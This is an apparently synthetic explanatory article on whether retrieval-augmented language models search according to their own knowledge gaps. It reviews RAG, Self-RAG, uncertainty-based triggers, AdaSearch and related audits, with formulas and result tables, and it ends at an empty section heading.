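# Whether retrieval-augmented language models search according to their own knowledge gaps

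## How a language model comes to search, and the two questions this raises

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it computes each token from a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. Developers set these numbers by training the model on text, and the numbers stay fixed until the model is trained again. The weights retain much of the factual content of the training text. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) had BART, a model of about 400 million parameters, continue a text on Ernest Hemingway that began with the words "The Sun". BART completed the title of his novel *The Sun Also Rises* with no document to copy from. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer from its weights, without any outside source.

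Parametric knowledge is limited to the training text, is thin on topics that few texts mention, and is hard for developers to revise or extend without further training. A model's output also does not reliably show where this knowledge ends, because the model can produce a fluent false answer, which researchers call a hallucination, in the same tone as a true one.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies text from outside at the moment of answering. In the system that gave the method its name, Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia, as it stood in December 2018, into 21 million passages of about 100 words each. One neural network turned every passage into a vector (a list of numbers), another did the same for the question, and the retriever picked the passages whose vectors had the largest inner product with the question's vector. BART then read the question joined to each of the best passages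 in turn, and the system combined the resulting answers, giving more weight to passages that matched the question better:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* an answer and *z* one of the *k* retrieved passages. The first factor is the probability the retriever gives the passage, and the second is the probability BART gives the answer when it has both the question and the passage. Every term of the sum includes a passage, so the system fetches Wikipedia text for every question, whether or not BART could have answered it alone.

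The gain was still large. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the RAG system gave the exact reference answer 44.5% of the time, against 34.5% for T5-11B, a far bigger model that answered from its weights alone. Lewis and colleagues also showed that new documents could update the answers without retraining. They listed 82 world leadership posts whose holder had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the same system who held each post, once with the older Wikipedia and once with the newer. When the edition matched the year asked about, the system was right for 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong edition, those figures fell to 12% and 4%.

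Retrieving for every question has drawbacks, however. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026), a paper on moving retrieved facts into a model's parameters, lists storage and extra computation among them. Anthropic's search service costs 10 dollars per 1,000 searches, plus the cost of processing the returned text, according to its developer documentation, *Web search tool*. An off-topic passage may also mislead the model and make its answer worse. The benefit of retrieval varies between models. Mallen, Asai and colleagues, in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), added Wikipedia passages to every question for a range of models and found that this significantly helped the smaller ones. Huang, Lu and colleagues write in *From Search to Decision* (2026), a survey of how training shapes information-seeking, that retrieval is no longer necessarily a fixed step before the answer.

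### What decides whether to retrieve

When retrieval is optional, a system needs some way to determine whether to retrieve for each question, which is called adaptive retrieval. OpenAI says its search models always retrieve from the web when developers use them through the Chat Completions interface, while its newer Responses API lets the model decide. "Decide" means only that the model's output determines whether a search takes place. Adaptive retrieval systems use three kinds of mechanism, which differ in where the decision is made.

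The simplest arrangement is a controller outside the model, which is a rule or scoring program that takes in the question and switches retrieval on or off before the model writes its answer. In late 2024 Google offered developers something close to this for its Gemini models, called "dynamic retrieval". Each prompt received a score between 0 and 1, higher where a web search was more likely to help, and the service searched when the score passed a threshold. The threshold was 0.3 by default, and developers could change it. According to Google's documentation, Gemini itself produced the score, which was tied to the prompt's need for up-to-date information, so the controller was not fully separate from the model. But the service still decided whether to search by comparing the score with the developer's threshold.

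In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, small by present standards, to decide when to retrieve by emitting a special token with the value yes, no or continue. The model predicts this token before it writes the next sentence. If the value is yes, a retriever fetches passages, and the model drafts a continuation from each. The model then grades the passages and drafts with further special tokens so that the system can keep the best. A developer can also set a threshold and trigger retrieval whenever the probability of yes, as a share of the total for all three values, exceeds it.

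Asai and colleagues asked GPT-4, a much larger model from OpenAI, whether finding documents on the web would help to produce a better response to a given instruction. They trained a 7-billion-parameter "critic" to imitate GPT-4's judgments, then used it to insert retrieval tokens, including yes, into the model's training text. This procedure does not check whether the model being trained could already answer. Its use of yes may therefore depend on what sort of question usually calls for documents, and only slightly on what the model knows.

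Today's widely used chat assistants search through a free tool call. The developer gives the model a description of a search tool along with the user's request. The model can then output a structured call containing the tool's name and a query, which Anthropic explains is carried out by either the developer's application or Anthropic's own servers. The results are added to the text the model is continuing, and it may search again or answer. OpenAI describes the most developed form, in which a reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before its answer) searches in the middle of those steps, analyses the results and decides whether to keep searching. Systems built around this loop are called search agents. The call is one of the model's many possible continuations, and no threshold or reserved yes-or-no token determines whether it searches.

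Developers describe in general terms when such calls occur. OpenAI gives the example of a request for information from after the model's training cut-off, the date at which its training text ends. Anthropic names information outside the training data as a reason to search, but a reader could sort most of the kinds of request it lists without knowing anything about the model: recent events, current prices, facts about people or companies that may have changed, and explicit requests to look something up. It lists established facts, mathematics and creative writing as suited to direct answers. Yet in the sample response on the same page, Anthropic's model Claude searches for the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon, which is an established fact. The sample illustrates a data format and is not evidence of how Claude behaves, but it does show that such categories fit actual questions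 only loosely.

Free tool calls also vary a great deal between models. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that the share of responses involving a web search had risen over time on all four platforms. They then sent an identical set of 1,000 prompts to one model from each company. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. (Half of the prompts came from conversations in which ChatGPT had searched, so these are not everyday rates.)

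Differences in knowledge could explain part of that spread, but not the change Amani and colleagues found when they varied only the instructions. OpenAI's o4-mini searched on 634 prompts under its own search guidelines and on 478 under those written for GPT-5.3-chat, although its weights, and therefore its parametric knowledge, were the same both times. Swapping the guidelines had less effect on GPT-5.3-chat, which went from 140 searches to 169 under o4-mini's. The model evidently matters more than the instructions, but these totals don't show which of its properties make the difference.

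### Two questions from an audit

Two questions from *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026), an audit of five commercial models, illustrate the problem. One asks for the main international agreement that regulates the trade in conventional arms. The answer, the Arms Trade Treaty, is textbook knowledge. The other asks which precious metal fell by Rs 3,900 in New Delhi on 18 November 2025, to Rs 125,800 per 10 grams. The answer is gold, a fact from a single day's market report.

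No model trained before that day can have read the report of the fall, but one might still guess well. The question came with four options (platinum, gold, silver and palladium), and, as Pathirage and Srijomkwan point out, the price is typical of gold. If such a model picks gold without searching, it has inferred the answer. A model trained in 2026 may have the report in its training text, in which case the question no longer falls outside its knowledge.

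Suppose an older model answers the arms question directly and searches before answering the metal question. A user would want this behavior, and at least three different processes could produce it.

The model may be responding to the date. One question contains "November 18, 2025" and the other contains no date. If training rewarded searches on questions containing recent years or words such as "latest", the model may have learned to search whenever they appear. A feature of the text that triggers a search in this way is a wording cue. A model that relied only on wording cues would also search on the arms treaty question if someone added a recent date to it, and would answer a question about last week's news from memory if the question contained no cue. Pathirage and Srijomkwan found that wording cues account for part of the searching in their audit.

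A search may also start from a sign of ignorance inside the model. When a model lacks an answer, its probabilities for the next token may be spread over many candidates instead of concentrated on one, and training can make the model search in response to this signal, just as it can for a date. This internal cue would serve the user better than a wording cue, since it could pick out an obscure fact from 1950 as readily as a price from last November. It would still be a trigger, because a model that searched on uncertainty alone would also search when asked how many coins the user has in his pocket, which it could not find on any web page.

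The remaining possibility is that the model searches because it judges that searching will get the answer. On this account, the model represents in some form that market reports record the day's metal prices, that the search tool can reach those reports, and that they will improve its answer. The search is then instrumental, so the model should stop searching if it learns that a search can't get the answer, for instance because the tool covers nothing after 2024. In a learned cue response, by contrast, a wording cue or an internal cue triggers the search because training rewarded searching after that cue, whether or not searching would now help.

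These processes are harder to separate than the outline suggests. The date in the metal question may trigger a search directly, or the model may infer from it that the event falls after the end of training, that the weights therefore cannot contain it, and that searching is the way to find out. Removing the date might stop the search in either case. A single model may also use both processes, searching because of a date in some cases and because of uncertainty in others.

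Any model that can choose to search raises two questions. One is whether its searching is gap-sensitive. A knowledge gap is a question that a particular model cannot reliably answer from its parametric knowledge, and searching is gap-sensitive if the model searches more often when it has such a gap than when it does not. The arms and metal questions fit that pattern, but they differ in wording as well as in whether the model knows the answer, so they cannot show that the gap explains the difference in searching. Testing that requires questions that look alike and differ only in whether the model knows the answer.

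The other question is whether the search is instrumental, which a yes to the first question does not settle. A model with a reliable internal cue would search for the metal price but not the treaty, even with the date removed, yet it might never represent what a search achieves. Conversely, a model with no grasp of its own gaps might search for everything because it represents search results as more accurate than its memory. Its searches would be instrumental but not gap-sensitive. Huang and colleagues make a related distinction, treating recognising uncertainty, deciding to retrieve and estimating whether retrieval is worthwhile as separate decisions.

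The difference may never show in ordinary use, since searching usually helps when a model lacks the relevant knowledge. But if the tool is broken, its index is out of date, or the answer is not on the web, an instrumental searcher that has detected the problem would stop or try something else, while a learned cue response would produce the same query as before.

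## What counts as a knowledge gap

The same question can be a knowledge gap for one model and not for another. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) object that earlier work on when models should use tools mostly gave each question one fixed label, chosen by human annotators or a strong model acting as judge. They gave four small open models the same 4,000 arithmetic problems without a calculator. By their measure, Qwen3-8B needed help with 14% of the problems and Llama-3.2-3B with 52%. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions, the four models' rates were much closer, between 26% and 31%, but the models often failed on different questions, so a fixed label for any of those questions would be wrong for at least one model.

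### How reliable an answer has to be

Whether a model has a knowledge gap depends on what it can answer reliably, and reliability has to be defined numerically. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same question may get a right answer in one run and a wrong one in the next. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token.

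Cheng and colleagues use a strict rule. They run the model *N* = 10 times without tools at temperature 0.7, and count the question as within its knowledge only if all ten answers are correct. If the model is right with probability *p* on each run, it passes with probability

$$P(\text{all } N \text{ correct}) = p^{N}$$

A model that is right 90% of the time therefore passes only 35% of tests, and one that is right 99% of the time still fails about 10%. Raising *N* makes the rule stricter. Cheng and colleagues want the rule to be conservative because, they argue, a model that only occasionally gets the answer may still benefit from outside help.

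Alternatively, a researcher can run the question many times, take the share of correct answers, and either set a threshold or leave the measure as a scale from 0 to 1. More runs make the estimate more precise but require generating more answers to every question. For a model whose true accuracy is 70%, the standard error of that share is about 14 percentage points with ten runs and 1.4 points with 1,024.

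Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 7 of 10 runs without searching, and then searches when it has a search tool. The search was needed if a gap means anything short of a correct answer in every run, but wasted if a gap means accuracy below 50%. A model that searches on many such questions would therefore count as gap-sensitive under the first rule and as over-searching under the second, meaning that it searches when this cannot improve the answer. Ten runs are also too few to establish whether the model's true accuracy is above 50%, since a model with a true accuracy of exactly 50% gets seven or more right about 17% of the time. It is safer to measure accuracy without a cutoff and test whether the model searches less often as its accuracy rises.

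Some researchers sort questions into several grades according to how well a model knows the answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses four: highly known, maybe known, weakly known and unknown. The grades are based on 16 sampled answers per question from open models of about 7 billion parameters, plus the answer the model gives when it always takes the most probable token. To judge the models' behavior, the paper then reduces the four grades to two groups, counting the first two grades as questions a model should answer and the other two as questions it should decline. Some questions in the second group still got correct answers.

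Two older proxies for a knowledge gap don't require running the model. Mallen and colleagues used the popularity of the person, place or thing in the question, because models tend to do worse on subjects that few texts mention. But popularity is the same for every model and describes only a tendency across many questions, so a given model may answer correctly about an obscure village and wrongly about a famous one. The other proxy is whether the fact came out after the model's training cut-off, which does vary between models. The weights almost certainly don't contain such a fact, though they may still support a good guess, as with the price of gold in New Delhi. Both proxies are useful for assembling test questions that a model will mostly fail or mostly pass, but they are weak grounds for calling any single search needed or wasted.

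### Need, utility and perceived need

A model that will fail a question without a search may also fail it with one. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases by running every question under three conditions: the model has no tool, must use the tool, or chooses whether to use it. They tested six open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models had a web search tool for three sets of questions and a calculator for three sets of arithmetic problems. The search tool returned up to five Google results, each with a title, a short extract and a web address.

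Let *s* be the quality of an answer on a scale from 0 to 1, with NT for no tool and AT for always using it. Search need is present when the score without the tool falls below an acceptable level τ, and search utility is the difference the tool makes:

$$\text{need}(x) = 1 \;\text{ if }\; s^{\text{NT}}(x) < \tau, \qquad \text{utility}(x) = s^{\text{AT}}(x) - s^{\text{NT}}(x)$$

Because no score exceeds 1, utility cannot exceed 1 − *s*<sup>NT</sup>. An answer that already scores 0.9 can gain at most 0.1 from a search but lose up to 0.9. Need depends only on the model and the question, whereas utility also depends on the tool. For example, Llama-3.2-3B got all 1,000 large multiplications wrong without a calculator, so its need was total, but the calculator's utility was zero because the model also got them all wrong with it. The model still called the calculator all 1,000 times.

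In the main search experiment, Wu and colleagues asked each model to write a paragraph on each of 500 names taken from real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o split each paragraph into separate claims and checked them on the web, and the paragraph's score was the share of claims that were correct. The researchers classed scores as low (up to 0.1), middle, or high (0.9 and above), and counted low and middle scores as a need to search.

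GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, needed help on 350 of the 500 names. Forced searching moved 154 of those answers (44%) into a higher band, left 188 in the same band and moved 8 to a lower one. Of the 150 answers already in the top band, 48 (32%) dropped. Search therefore helps mainly where the model needs it, but the counts exaggerate the contrast because answers in the top band cannot rise. They also miss improvements within a band. Searching raised the raw score of 61% of the paragraphs, but the model chose to search for only 30% of the names.

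For one of the names, "Sky Blue", GPT-OSS-120B described the color without searching and scored 1. When it searched, it found pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and an American women's team called Sky Blue FC. It wrote about the two clubs and scored 0.58. Wu and colleagues give this as an example of negative utility, which it is by their measure. But the paragraph on the color consisted of safe generalities, and a user who had the football club in mind would have preferred the second answer despite its errors. When Wu and colleagues scored the answers for completeness and relevance instead, searching lowered the scores of only 11.4% and 8.5%, respectively, of the answers that had top marks. Zhou and colleagues found a clearer harm. When given only irrelevant documents, their models tended to decline questions they could otherwise have answered.

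Perceived need is a model's self-reported need for help. Wu and colleagues measured it with three prompts that didn't describe any search tool. One asked for a yes-or-no field on whether the model needed a tool, another asked whether it needed help, and the third asked whether it knew the answer. They then compared these reports with what each model did when it could search.

| Model | Score without search | Score when always searching | Score when choosing | Share of names searched by choice | Share of names where searching raised the score |
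|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 61% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 56% | 51% |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 95% | 60% |
| Llama3.2-3B-IT | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% | 57% |
| Mistral3.1-24B-IT | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% | 51% |
| Gemma3-27B-IT | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 92% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 39% |

Perceived need could not have predicted searching on this task for two of the seven models, because Llama searched for every name and Mistral for none, whatever they reported. Gemma and Qwen3-30B-IT searched so often that their reports could make little difference. Only GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-5.5 varied their searching enough for a strong relation to be possible. Wu and colleagues describe reports and calls as consistently related across the models but not perfectly aligned, and add that small changes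 in the prompt noticeably changed what a model reported. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-5.5 rarely reported needing the calculator and sometimes called it after reporting no need. A model's rate of searching also varies between tasks. Mistral, which never searched for a name, searched on 80% of a set of short factual questions.

Those short questions also show that search can hurt a strong model on average. GPT-5.5 answered 65% of them correctly with no search and 57% when it had to search. When it could choose, it searched on 49% and got 66% right, while searching improved its answer on only 11%. That 11% and the model's 39% in the table are partly due to chance, because GPT-5.5 ran at temperature 1 and some answers will have differed between conditions anyway.

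Wu and colleagues also infer "perceived utility" from the call itself. If the model searched, they assume it expected a benefit. This presupposes that the model searches in order to gain something, but a learned response to a cue would produce the same call. Their data show how well calls match need and utility, but do not show what produces the calls.

### Three hard cases

The definition of a gap is easy to apply when a fact was absent from the model's training data, but harder to apply when the weights contain relevant information that is unstable, out of date or wrong.

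The first case is a fact that the model holds but recalls unreliably, as in the 7-in-10 example. Under the strict rule, this is a gap. Wu and colleagues ran their open models at temperature 0, where this model would probably give its most common answer, which is correct, and so appear not to need a search. In a sense both results are correct, because the fact is in the weights but a single sampled answer is still wrong 30% of the time. A system that has detected this weakness has reason to search, but it could also answer eleven times and keep the majority answer, which would be right about 92% of the time if the runs were independent. Searching is the better choice only if answers based on search results are right more often than that, or if one search takes fewer resources than ten extra answers. A model's decision not to search therefore doesn't show that it failed to detect its gap.

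A stale fact is a different kind of gap, because the model may recall its training data perfectly. The question set published with *To Call or Not to Call* includes a question about who the mayor of Paris is, with Anne Hidalgo as the answer. A model that names her ten times out of ten passes the strict rule, and will still pass after someone else takes office unless the answer key is updated. A gap must therefore be defined for a particular model on a particular date. The model's uncertainty is little help in detecting a stale fact, since the model may be very confident in the old name. Two more useful pieces of information are that mayors change and that time has passed since training. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the instructions to GPT-OSS-120B included the second, giving a knowledge cut-off of June 2024 and a current date of 9 March 2026.

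A system that knows its gaps should search for the mayor even if the mayor turns out not to have changed. The measures above would then count the search as unneeded, because they use the outcome, which the model did not have when it chose. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their best possible policy also relies on outcomes. It picks the better of the two results in hindsight, which no real system could do. Some searches scored as waste in an audit are therefore reasonable precautions. On this question, a model that responds only to the word "current" will also look just as prudent as one that has worked out why the word matters.

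The last case is a confident false belief, where the model gives the same wrong answer in every run. Its accuracy is zero, so it has a gap by any rule that checks answers against the truth. But some measures check only whether the answers agree with each other, which can't distinguish a firm false belief from knowledge. Xu, Wang and colleagues, in *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models*, use consistency as one of two ways to estimate what a model knows, and Zhou and colleagues compute the share of sampled answers that match the most common one. The problem seems to extend beyond rare cases. Without documents, the models that Zhou and colleagues tested were slightly underconfident on the questions they knew best and overconfident on all the other groups.

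When a model is confident in a false belief, the user would want it to search, but a model that searches only when it is uncertain will not. This model has failed to detect the gap. It may still search when it does detect one, so a low search rate on false beliefs is weak evidence about whether detected gaps lead to searches. To catch such errors, a model would need information beyond its confidence in the current answer, for instance that its confident answers on drug doses or local law have often been wrong.

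## Methods that make retrieval conditional, and what each one responds to

A knowledge gap is defined by comparison with the correct answer, which a system in use does not have. The system therefore has to decide whether to search based on something it can measure beforehand. Some methods use the wording or subject of the question, and others use the model's output or internal activity. When developers train a model to decide, what it responds to also depends on where the training labels come from.

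### Self-RAG, step by step

For Self-RAG (2023), Asai and colleagues added four "reflection tokens" to the vocabulary of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The model requests retrieval by emitting the Retrieve token described earlier, the only one of the four that affects whether a search happens. Its third value, continue, means that the model goes on using passages it already has. A relevance token marks each retrieved passage as relevant or irrelevant, and a support token marks how well the passage supports the sentence the model has drafted from it (fully, partly or not at all). A usefulness token rates the whole response from 1 to 5.

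To train the critic, a copy of Llama 2-7B, Asai and colleagues collected about 12,600 GPT-4 judgments on whether to retrieve, plus thousands for each of the other reflection tokens. The critic matched GPT-4 on 93.8% of the retrieval judgments in a test set. They then ran it on 145,619 pairs of instructions and answers from existing collections, which ranged from chat logs to Natural Questions. Where it marked retrieval as needed, a retriever searched with the instruction and the finished answer together, and the researchers inserted a passage and the matching reflection tokens into the answer. Finally, they trained the generator, which answers users without the critic, to predict this annotated text token by token, but left the passages out of the training objective.

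When developers use the optional threshold, the formula in the paper's appendix leaves out continue and triggers a search when

$$\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})} > \delta$$

Asai and colleagues set the threshold δ to 0.2 for most tasks, so the system searches unless "no" is at least four times as probable as "yes". For a task that required citations, they set it to 0, so in practice the system searches every time.

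### What GPT-4 judged

GPT-4 judged whether documents from the web would help with an instruction, using a prompt that included seven worked examples. One was the question "What is the capital of France?", labeled yes with the explanation that the fact is widely known but documents can still help. Requests for three health tips and for an account of cellular respiration were also labeled yes. Requests to write a short story, reorder the words of a sentence and compute the area of a circle were labeled no.

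A different prompt, for sentences in the middle of an answer, gave GPT-4 the instruction, the preceding sentences, a passage and the next sentence, taken from the existing answer in the collection. GPT-4 then judged whether the passage was enough to verify that next sentence. Neither prompt contained anything Llama 2 had written or any record of what it could answer.

The labels therefore depend on the text alone. Asai and colleagues trained generators of 7 and 13 billion parameters on the same collection, although the larger base model knew more. Without retrieval, it answered 38.5% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA correctly, against 30.5% for the smaller one. A question that only the larger model could answer had the same label for both. Training on such labels favors any features that predict GPT-4's judgment, and the form and subject of a request predict it well without indicating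 which facts the model lacks. Asai and colleagues checked 20 of GPT-4's retrieval labels by hand and agreed with 95% of them, but they checked whether the labels fit the instruction, not whether they fit Llama 2's knowledge.

The retrieval token could still reflect ignorance even though no label rewarded it, because the generator computes the token's probability from the same internal activity that it uses to answer. This is especially possible for a graded probability, but the France example is evidence against it, and Asai and colleagues did not test it on questions matched in wording. They instead varied δ and found that retrieving less often reduced accuracy more on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known subjects, than on a set of health claims. Retrieval was evidently more useful for PopQA, but the result does not show that the token identified the generator's knowledge gaps within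 either set.

Besides filling knowledge gaps, Self-RAG is meant to give answers that a reader can check. On two question sets, only 2% of its correct answers were missing from the passages it had retrieved, compared with 15 to 20% for three other models. If a user wants a source for the capital of France, it makes sense to search even if the model knows the answer well.

The question alone may be enough to decide whether to retrieve. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) makes this decision using 27 features that don't require running the language model, such as the popularity of the subject and the type of question. It reports answers about as good as those of other adaptive methods with much less computation, and better results than uncertainty-based methods on complex questions. Models share many of their gaps, so this kind of trigger can make a system search more often where its model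 fails. Such a system is gap-sensitive by the definition used so far, but it would keep searching for an obscure fact even after its model had learned it.

Like Self-RAG, *SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) trains models on labels that do not depend on what those models know. GPT-4o broke questions into steps and marked each step as needing a tool or not, guided by the answers and categories in the source data. For questions about current affairs, for example, the data mixed fast-changing facts with slow-changing ones. The paper reports that training five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on the result cut tool use by 24% and improved their answers, but the labels do not distinguish what the 7-billion-parameter model knows from what the 70-billion-parameter model knows.

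### Signals from the model itself

Other methods measure something about the particular model. The most direct signal is low probability on the tokens of its answer. In FLARE, a method from 2023, the system retrieves when a token's probability falls below a threshold, then regenerates the text from there. A related measure is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens:

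$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

Here *p*<sub>t</sub>(*v*) is the probability of token *v* at position *t*. A system can take the mean or maximum over the answer and retrieve when that value is high.

This signal can trigger retrieval when only the wording is uncertain. Suppose a model that can correctly name the capital of France is equally likely to begin its reply with "Paris" or with "The", as in "The capital is Paris". The entropy at that position is the maximum for two options, even though the model doesn't need to look up the answer. DRAGIN, a 2024 method, reduces the problem by ignoring common function words, but a choice between "New York" and "NYC" would still register as uncertainty. The signal also fails to trigger retrieval when the model assigns high probability to every token of a false answer.

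Another signal is disagreement between sampled answers, which a system can measure by how similar their wording is on average. Paraphrasing can lower this similarity even when the answers agree, and so can questions with many correct answers. For example, a model asked to name a Hemingway novel may give a different correct title each time. Rowen, a 2024 method, compares answers across English and Chinese or across different models. Inconsistent answers may reflect weak Chinese or gaps in the other model's knowledge, so they are only indirect evidence of a gap in the original model's knowledge.

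A system can also ask the model whether it needs to retrieve. *RetrievalQA* (2024) describes a prompt that asks for a yes or no answer, which removes the need for a threshold. The wording of the prompt can change the answer, as Wu and colleagues found with their questions about perceived need. *Self-Knowledge Guided Retrieval Augmentation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses such prompts and two alternatives, a trained classifier and a search for the most similar questions among those with known labels. The search can trigger retrieval for a new question merely because it resembles questions the model could not answer.

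Developers can instead train the model on its own failures. They have it answer a set of questions without searching, label the ones it gets wrong, and train it to search on those. The model may still learn to search by topic rather than by what it knows. If most of its failures concern minor footballers, it can easily earn the reward by searching for every minor footballer, including the few it knows. *SAAS* (2026) argues that labels taken from the original model can also go out of date, because the model may become able during training to answer from memory questions that at first needed a search. It therefore keeps comparing the current model's attempts with and without search.

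### How well uncertainty finds the gaps

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compares 27 general measures of uncertainty with eight methods designed for adaptive retrieval. The tests used one open model, Llama 3.1-8B, with Wikipedia as the source and 500 questions from each of six standard sets. Three sets contain questions about single facts, and the other three contain multi-hop questions, which require joining facts from more than one place.

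Besides the share of correct answers, they measured self-knowledge, meaning how well a method's score separates the questions the model gets wrong without retrieval from those it gets right. One measure is ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model gets wrong has a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen question it gets right. A score unrelated to the model's knowledge has an ROC-AUC of 0.5. The table shows results for one single-fact dataset, TriviaQA, and one multi-hop dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA. Adaptive-RAG uses a separate classifier to assign each question to no retrieval, one retrieval or several.

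| Method | TriviaQA: correct | Searches per question | ROC-AUC | 2Wiki: correct | Searches per question | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 63.6% | 0 | – | 31.8% | 0 | – |
| Always retrieve once | 61.0% | 1 | – | 37.4% | 1 | – |
| Mean entropy | 65.0% | 0.30 | 0.72 | 37.8% | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Similarity of sampled answers | 64.6% | 0.22 | 0.74 | 37.6% | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| FLARE | 64.8% | 1.39 | 0.57 | 42.4% | 2.85 | 0.62 |
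| DRAGIN | 66.6% | 2.06 | 0.52 | 45.6% | 2.92 | 0.46 |
| Rowen (hybrid) | 65.6% | 6.93 | 0.43 | 44.4% | 7.85 | 0.48 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 62.8% | 0.54 | 0.49 | 45.4% | 2.64 | 0.71 |

On TriviaQA, the simple measures nearly matched the best purpose-built method with a fraction of the searches. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also describe the results on multi-hop questions as comparable, which is generous for 2WikiMultiHopQA, where DRAGIN led by almost eight points. The difference probably comes from searching several times, which the simple measures never did, and not from better knowledge of when to search, since DRAGIN's self-knowledge score on that set was no better than chance. A system can evidently answer well without detecting its gaps. (DRAGIN decides token by token, so a single score per question may understate what it detects.)

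The purpose-built methods also ran the language model more often. On TriviaQA, DRAGIN ran it about four times per question and the Rowen hybrid 53 times, compared with 1.2 or 1.3 times for the two simple measures. The counts for the simple measures equal one plus the number of searches, so they seem to leave out the several sampled answers that the similarity measure needs to compare. The true count for that measure would then be higher.

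SeaKR, which estimates uncertainty from the model's internal states, had the best self-knowledge scores on all three single-fact sets, from 0.64 to 0.78. On the multi-hop sets, its scores fell to between 0.37 and 0.56. Mean entropy was steadier, scoring 0.62 to 0.74 across all six sets. These scores are well above chance but far from reliable. The paper's plain accuracy figures are higher but can mislead. On MuSiQue, the hardest set, mean entropy classified 90% of questions correctly, but the model failed about 89% of them without retrieval, so always searching would have been about as accurate.

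Uncertainty scores come from the model, but to use any of them, the researchers had to train a small classifier that turned the score into a decision about whether to search. When they trained these classifiers on one question set and applied them to another, the share of correct answers usually fell by less than 4%. Self-knowledge held up worse. Many changes were close to zero, but there were larger losses and no gains, and the systems tended to search more often. This may be partly because the sets differ so much in difficulty. The model fails on 36% of TriviaQA questions and 89% of MuSiQue questions, so a threshold set on one will work poorly on the other.

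### An explicit judgment before the search

A model could learn to make this judgment itself. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning, which has a model make repeated attempts and raises the probability of those that earn a reward. In the first stage, the model was rewarded for answering questions correctly under two sets of instructions, one requiring it to rely on memory and the other allowing it to search. Lin and colleagues then collected several answers from memory to each training question and labeled the question as answerable without a search if at least half were correct.

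In the second stage, the model had to write out reasoning about whether it knew enough and finish with yes or no. The reward depended only on whether that last word matched the label, so training did not check whether the written reasoning produced the yes or no. In the finished system, a yes leads to the instructions for answering from memory and a no to those for searching.

The main tests used two open 3-billion-parameter models, seven question sets and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Lin and colleagues compared AdaSearch with Search-R1, an earlier method that gives a model access to search and rewards it only for a correct final answer. Models trained with Search-R1 searched on almost every question.

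| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, Search-R1 | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| Correct, AdaSearch | 36.0% | 39.0% |
| Correct, trained without search | 23.1% | 29.6% |
| When AdaSearch skipped the search: share answerable from memory | 45.1% | 53.0% |
| Of questions answerable from memory: share where AdaSearch skipped the search | 68.8% | 71.4% |

AdaSearch made 34 to 38% fewer searches, and its accuracy was about two points lower. Lin and colleagues rate its decisions about when to search with an F1 score, which combines the last two rows of the table, and report 54.0 for Qwen and 60.6 for Llama. They list a Qwen model that never searches at 23.1, but their formula gives it about 36, because it skips the search on every question it can answer. AdaSearch's lead over that model is therefore smaller than it appears, but still clear.

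The fourth row is a better measure of gap-sensitivity. If Qwen had skipped searches at random, it could have answered about 23% of the skipped questions, and AdaSearch raised this to 45%. Qwen's choices therefore follow its knowledge to some extent, but it still got more than half of the skipped questions wrong.

Lin and colleagues also tested simpler rewards, which gave lower accuracy than their two-stage version. When they subtracted 0.05 from the reward for each search, Qwen skipped more of the searches it needed, and its accuracy fell to 33.2%. Rewarding choices that matched labels from the untrained model gave 34.1%. They suspect that those labels were outdated, which is the problem *SAAS* raises. But updating the labels continuously during training gave only 35.2%, still below the two-stage version, so up-to-date labels alone do not explain its advantage. They trained no model larger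 than 7 billion parameters.

Two later methods extend this idea. *MetaRAG* (2026) probes at every step whether the model "believes" it can answer, and compares this with whether it then searches. *KbSD* (2026) classifies questions by the model's certainty, the stability of its answers and the quality of what the retriever finds. Retrieval quality is information about the search rather than the model, and none of the uncertainty measures include it.

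### When confidence repays its cost

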